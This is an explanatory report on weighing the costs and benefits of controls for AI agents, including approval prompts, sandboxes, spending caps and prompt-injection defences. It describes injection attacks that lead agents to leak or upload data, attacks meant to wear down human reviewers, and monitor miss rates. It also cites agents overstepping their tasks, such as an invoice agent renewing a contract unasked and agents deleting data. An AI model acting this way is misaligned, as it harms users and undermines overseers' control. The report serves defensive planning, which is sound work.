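The loss a control avoids is each threat's expected annual loss multiplied by the share of that loss the control would prevent, added up over every threat the control affects. The running cost covers software and the people who maintain it. Lost work covers the time staff spend on approvals and the tasks agents no longer finish.

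The company doesn't know what unreported incidents cost, so it has three sets of expected losses and repeats the calculation for each. It can adopt a control that produces a net gain under all three sets and reject one that produces a net loss under all three. If the result differs between sets, the company needs better data or has to decide without knowing whether the control is worthwhile.

### Four controls

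The company considers four controls, with invented costs and effects. First, staff could approve every task before an agent carries it out. At one minute per task and $90 an hour, 400,000 approvals would cost $600,000. The company assumes they would halve the loss from every threat.

A narrower rule would require approval for only the 2% of tasks that do something irreversible, or that send confidential data out after the agent has read material from outsiders. Those 8,000 approvals would cost $12,000. They would cut losses from threat A (leaks through prompt injection) by 60% and from threat B (destructive action) by 50%.

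Vetting every package and tool before the company's agents use it would cost $40,000 a year and cut threat C (malicious tools and packages) by 70%. An automatic spending cap would cost $2,000 a year and cut threat D (runaway spending) by 90%.

| Control | Annual cost | Net gain, raw counts | Net gain, corrected counts, equal losses | Net gain, corrected counts, cheaper unreported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
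| Approval of every task | $600,000 | −$553,600 | −$411,000 | −$539,300 |
| Approval of selected tasks | $12,000 | +$14,400 | +$132,000 | +$26,200 |
| Vetted components | $40,000 | −$14,800 | +$44,000 | −$8,900 |
| Spending cap | $2,000 | +$5,200 | +$7,000 | +$5,400 |

With raw counts, for example, selective approval saves 60% of the $20,000 in expected losses from leaks and 50% of the $28,800 in expected losses from destructive actions. The total saving is $26,400, or $14,400 after subtracting the cost of the approvals.

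Better data on unreported incidents would change only the decision on vetted components. Vetting pays if malicious packages cost the company more than about $57,000 a year, which they do if an unreported incident costs at least a quarter as much as a reported one. The company could lose up to $14,800 a year by buying vetting that doesn't pay for itself, or miss a gain of up to $44,000 a year by going without vetting that would. If it had to decide today and thought the three sets equally likely, it would buy vetting and gain about $6,800 a year on average.

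When two controls act on the same threat, their gains can't just be added together. If every leak causes the same loss, selective approval, which stops 60% of leaks, cuts the expected loss from $200,000 to $80,000. Adding a mail filter that also stops 60% of leaks would then save $48,000 rather than the $120,000 it would save alone, assuming the two controls fail independently. The company should therefore start with the control that has the largest gain, then recalculate the gains of the others.

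### Why approving everything fails

The four threats together cost $378,000 a year, or about 95 cents per task, even under the highest of the three sets. A one-minute check costs $1.50, so checking every task would lose money even if it prevented every incident. Selective approval saves money because it concentrates on risky tasks, where each check avoids $3.30 to $18 in losses.

When a typical decision carries more risk, checking all of them can be worthwhile. Srivastava and Sah model this choice by splitting the expected loss per decision into three factors:

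expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and the degree of automation) × average severity

One method adds the costs of automation and human oversight, and looks for the degree of automation with the lowest total. In an invented example, a bank uses AI to assess 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that does harm costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures do harm, and the bank loses $1,275,000 a month. With review, 15% do harm, and the bank loses $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the bank saves $950,000 a month overall.

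Without review, the bank's system does harm 25,500 times per million decisions, compared with 6.5 incidents per million tasks at the invented company. At that rate, reviewers who prevented only a tenth of the bank's losses would still save more than they cost.

Each control changes one of the three factors. Vetting packages makes failures rarer, an approval step stops a failure before it does harm, and a backup reduces the harm. However, Srivastava and Sah have not tested the model on incident data, and they assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures.

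### Approval fatigue

People often approve requests without reading them, especially after many harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

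An experiment published with the 97% figure is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 143 times (13.6%). The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

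Anthropic had a reason to make manual approval look bad, since it was announcing that the automated check would become the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved an agent's steps one at a time did much better than the testers, letting through 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%).

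The difference between these results can change whether selective approval is worthwhile for the invented company. If approvals stopped only 13.6% of losses from leaks and destructive actions, instead of the assumed 60% and 50% respectively, selective approval would lose $5,400 a year using raw counts and $2,700 if unreported incidents cost less than reported ones. It would gain $21,700 if they cost the same. It has to stop about a quarter of those losses to save more than it costs in all three cases.

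The company can measure its reviewers' attention by mixing fake dangerous requests in with the real ones. It can also avoid long runs of requests by dividing them among reviewers. Its 8,000 approvals a year come to about 32 per working day, which four people could share at eight each.

Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

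A command that is harmless by itself can be dangerous because of what the agent did earlier, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Emailing an attachment is ordinary unless the agent has just copied customer records into it. An approval prompt should therefore name the data, the recipient and the outside material the agent has read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone, and asking for extra confirmation if it can't.

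In the same study, one practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The company should apply a refusal to the result the agent was pursuing, such as sending the file, as well as to the specific command.

Attackers could deliberately exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Under threat A, an outsider could send many emails that each trigger a routine approval, then one that requests the customer list.

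### Choosing which actions to check

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that warrant a check include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

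For attacks through prompt injection, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It can process untrustworthy material, such as emails from strangers.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

To leak data to an attacker, an agent has to read the attacker's instructions, reach something worth stealing and send it out. An agent should therefore be able to do at most two of these in one session. If a task requires all three, a person must approve what the agent does, or the company must use another reliable check.

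The invented company's email assistant has all three properties. Meta describes three ways to fix an assistant like this. The company could let it read email only from trusted senders, but that wouldn't work for answering customers' complaints. It could remove access to private data, which would work for general questions about opening hours or prices. It could also let the assistant send email only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

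A mixture of controls would suit the company best. The assistant could answer general questions in sessions without access to customer records, and staff would check replies in sessions with access. This keeps approvals down to 2% of tasks, but the share could be far higher if staff had to check every reply to an outsider. At $1.50 per check, and with the same losses avoided, selective approval costs more than it saves once it covers more than 4.4% of tasks, if losses are estimated from raw counts.

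Meta's rule has limits, several of which Meta acknowledges. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, so a coding agent that reads only trusted files can satisfy the rule and still delete a database (threat B). A person can approve a dangerous draft without checking it carefully. Some useful agents run in the background, where waiting for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also comes with no measurement of how many attacks it prevents, so the company's 60% figure is still an assumption.

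A second AI model can do some of the checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that may read files and edit those inside its project without a check, since developers can review such edits through version control. The second model checks most of the riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

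In an early test on 10,000 real actions, this check blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Although the check later beat the human testers, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

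Employees could write their own rules in advance, which might let the company avoid both prompts and classifiers. In the first 94 valid responses to the preregistered experiment, however, such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval (95% interval about 10 to 40 points).

### Limits that don't depend on attention

Some controls work whether or not anyone is paying attention, and they add no approval time.

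**Narrow permissions** give an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an imagined invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within its limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends enforcing each limit as close as possible to where the action takes effect, for example by having the payment system refuse amounts above a threshold.

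Permissions can be fine-grained. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can have read-only access to a folder, read and write access, or read and write access without the ability to delete. The last would prevent deletions under threat B, but the agent could still overwrite a file with useless content.

A sandbox limits which files a program can change and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that both limits are necessary. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within those limits, but this figure doesn't show whether incidents fell.

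Sandboxes take work to maintain because staff have to configure each new capability. They can also interfere with other defences. For example, companies' security software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine where Cowork ran, and Anthropic could only offer activity logs that administrators retrieve afterwards.

Data can still leak through an approved address. Cowork's sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's service. Someone reported that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the session's own access token.

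Being able to **undo** changes limits the damage after a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that staff can return a system to a known good state. For threat B, this may be the best value of any control, since backups need little beyond storage and regular tests and don't slow anyone down, though they can't undo a leak under threat A.

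**Vetted components** are packages and tools that someone has checked, usually in specific versions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package that many agents use to reach language models. In March 2026 a poisoned version was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A company that waited a week before installing updates would probably have avoided it.

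Checking a tool once isn't enough, however. The publisher of another tool, postmark-mcp, released 15 clean versions before adding a line that stole data. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the company approves it. The $40,000 for vetting must therefore cover repeated checks, as well as the hours developers lose waiting for packages.

**A spending cap** stops an agent automatically when it reaches a limit. The company's cap needs to count calls as they happen, not wait for billing data, because losses can grow quickly. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. A cap that is too low will interrupt legitimate jobs. With staff time at $90 an hour, the cap still saves money under raw counts as long as these interruptions take up less than about 57 hours a year.

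### Work lost to injection defences

A defence against prompt injection can stop an agent from doing its job. Researchers measure this by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the defence, while no attack is under way. The table gives results from *AutoDojo* (2026), *AgentSys* (2026), *RAISED* (2026) and *PIPETTE* (2026) on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking and travel tasks.

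| Defence | How it works | Model | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, in *AutoDojo* | Filters out all content it flags | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Fell from 89.5% to 54.4% |
| CaMeL and IsolateGPT, in *AgentSys* | Hold the agent to a rigid sequence of steps | GPT-4o-mini | Fell by more than half |
| RAISED, in *RAISED* | Trains the model to resist injections | Gemma | Roughly unchanged |
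| PIPETTE, in *PIPETTE* | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions but use the rest of the content | Qwen3.6-27B | Fell from 93.81% to 92.78% |

A filter loses work because it discards useful material along with the attack. If it flags a customer's email, the agent can't answer the complaint in it. Fixed sequences of actions fail when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested a static defence on open-ended tasks and found that it stopped every attack but the agents completed no tasks. Reminding the model of the user's request kept the agents useful but gave little protection.

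PIGuard provided particularly little protection for the amount of work lost. Fewer than 10% of the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without it. Adding PIGuard reduced that to zero, but attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

The trained defences from late 2026 suggest that a large loss of work isn't inevitable. RAISED cut successful attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. However, the results for RAISED and PIPETTE, another of these defences, come from the researchers who designed them, and PIPETTE did less well when attackers adapted. Under those attacks, Qwen3.6-27B completed 87.5% to 90% of its tasks with PIPETTE, compared with 97.5% without it.

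The company can convert such percentages into dollars. Suppose the email assistant handles 100,000 of the 400,000 tasks, and each failed task takes up five minutes of staff time, worth $7.50. A defence that lowered the task success rate by 35.1 percentage points would cost about $263,000 a year, more than the highest estimate for all leaks ($200,000). One that lowered it by 1.03 points would cost about $7,700. If the expected loss from leaks is estimated from raw counts, that defence would have to prevent 39% of leaks to pay for itself. If selective approval had already reduced the expected loss to $8,000, it would have to prevent nearly all the remaining leaks.

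Benchmark tasks differ from the assistant's real work, so the company should try a defence on a sample of its own emails before relying on these figures.

Controls that make legitimate work difficult can also reduce protection. OpenAI warns that they can drive people to less controlled tools. As evidence of this, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Removing obstacles may also raise output. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others, although this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first.

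### When the calculation should not decide

The law can require a control that costs more than it saves. DORA, an EU law, gives financial firms four hours to report a major incident, according to Help Net Security. NIS2, which covers essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours. A firm subject to either needs monitoring good enough to meet the deadline. New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day reporting limits apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they wouldn't affect the invented company.

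A company can still choose how to meet a legal duty. If a regulator requires human oversight of a hiring agent, the company can compare how much work would be lost to each review step that would satisfy the regulator. It should also check that reviewers catch errors, since a signature on every decision does little to protect applicants if nobody reads the file.

The calculation should include harm to outsiders even if the company never pays for it. If unreported incidents are cheaper, vetting components costs the company $8,900 a year more than it saves. But vetting also prevents 0.28 malicious-package incidents a year (70% of 0.4). If each incident also costs customers or business partners an average of $32,000 that the company doesn't reimburse, vetting saves more than it costs overall. A company that leaves out such losses will buy too little protection.

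A loss the company couldn't survive also needs separate treatment. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs $5 million and bankrupts the company. The expected loss is $50,000, so a $70,000 control that removed this risk would fail the test by $20,000. The owners might reasonably buy it anyway, as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss. They should decide which losses are intolerable before they see the price of the control. Otherwise, they could justify any control they already favoured by calling the loss intolerable.

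The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible advice for a company with no incident data. Followed strictly, it would rule out the invented company's email assistant, which reads customer records. So before comparing controls, the company could reasonably ask whether to run the assistant at all. It can answer in the same way, by weighing the work the assistant saves against the losses that would remain.

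### Revising the ratings

Once a control is in place, the company needs two ratings for each threat it affects, one with the control and one without. With equal losses, the spending cap reduces the expected annual loss from threat D from $10,000 to $1,000. A manager who saw only the $1,000 figure might cancel the cap because it costs $2,000 a year, and the expected annual loss would then return to $10,000.

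The firms in the pool already had some controls, so even the $10,000 is not strictly the inherent risk. The company should therefore list the controls that each rating assumes.

It gets harder over time to rate the threat as it would be without the control, because a good control prevents incidents that would otherwise be recorded. The company can use its log of blocked attempts instead. If the cap stopped four runaway jobs last year, someone can estimate how long each would have run before staff noticed. If the cap never stopped anything, the threat may have faded, perhaps because a newer model no longer gets stuck in loops. The company could then test the new model without the cap on a small, closed account before deciding whether to remove the cap.

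New incidents can also show that a rating is too low. With corrected counts and no new controls, the company expects 0.8 destructive actions a year. Suppose it has three. Under the Poisson model, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/2) ≈ 0.047

Under the old rating, the chance of three or more incidents in a year was about 5%, which is low enough to call for a new rating but doesn't prove the old one was wrong. A company that watches four threats, each with a 5% chance of such a false alarm, will get at least one in about 19% of years. The team should first check the cause numbers, in case a single fault caused all three incidents. If selective approval had already been in force, the company would have expected only 0.4 incidents, and the chance of three or more would have been about 0.8%. In that case, the team should also ask whether reviewers had approved the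 three actions.

The new rating depends on how much the company trusts the pool. If it gives the pool's corrected record full weight, three incidents in its own 400,000 tasks raise the estimate only from about 2.0 to 2.2 per million tasks. If it counts each pool task as a tenth of one of its own tasks, the estimate rises to 3.4 per million, or about 1.4 destructive actions a year. A surprising year is a reason to give the pool less weight, because it suggests that the company's agents differ from those at other firms.

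The company should review its ratings without waiting for an incident. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a different environment to run in. If the email assistant gained the power to issue refunds, for example, its old ratings would not cover the money it could now give away. The company should also recheck how much work is lost to the controls. If the share of tasks that require approval has risen from 2% to 5%, selective approval is no longer worth the lost work under raw counts, even if the threats haven't changed.
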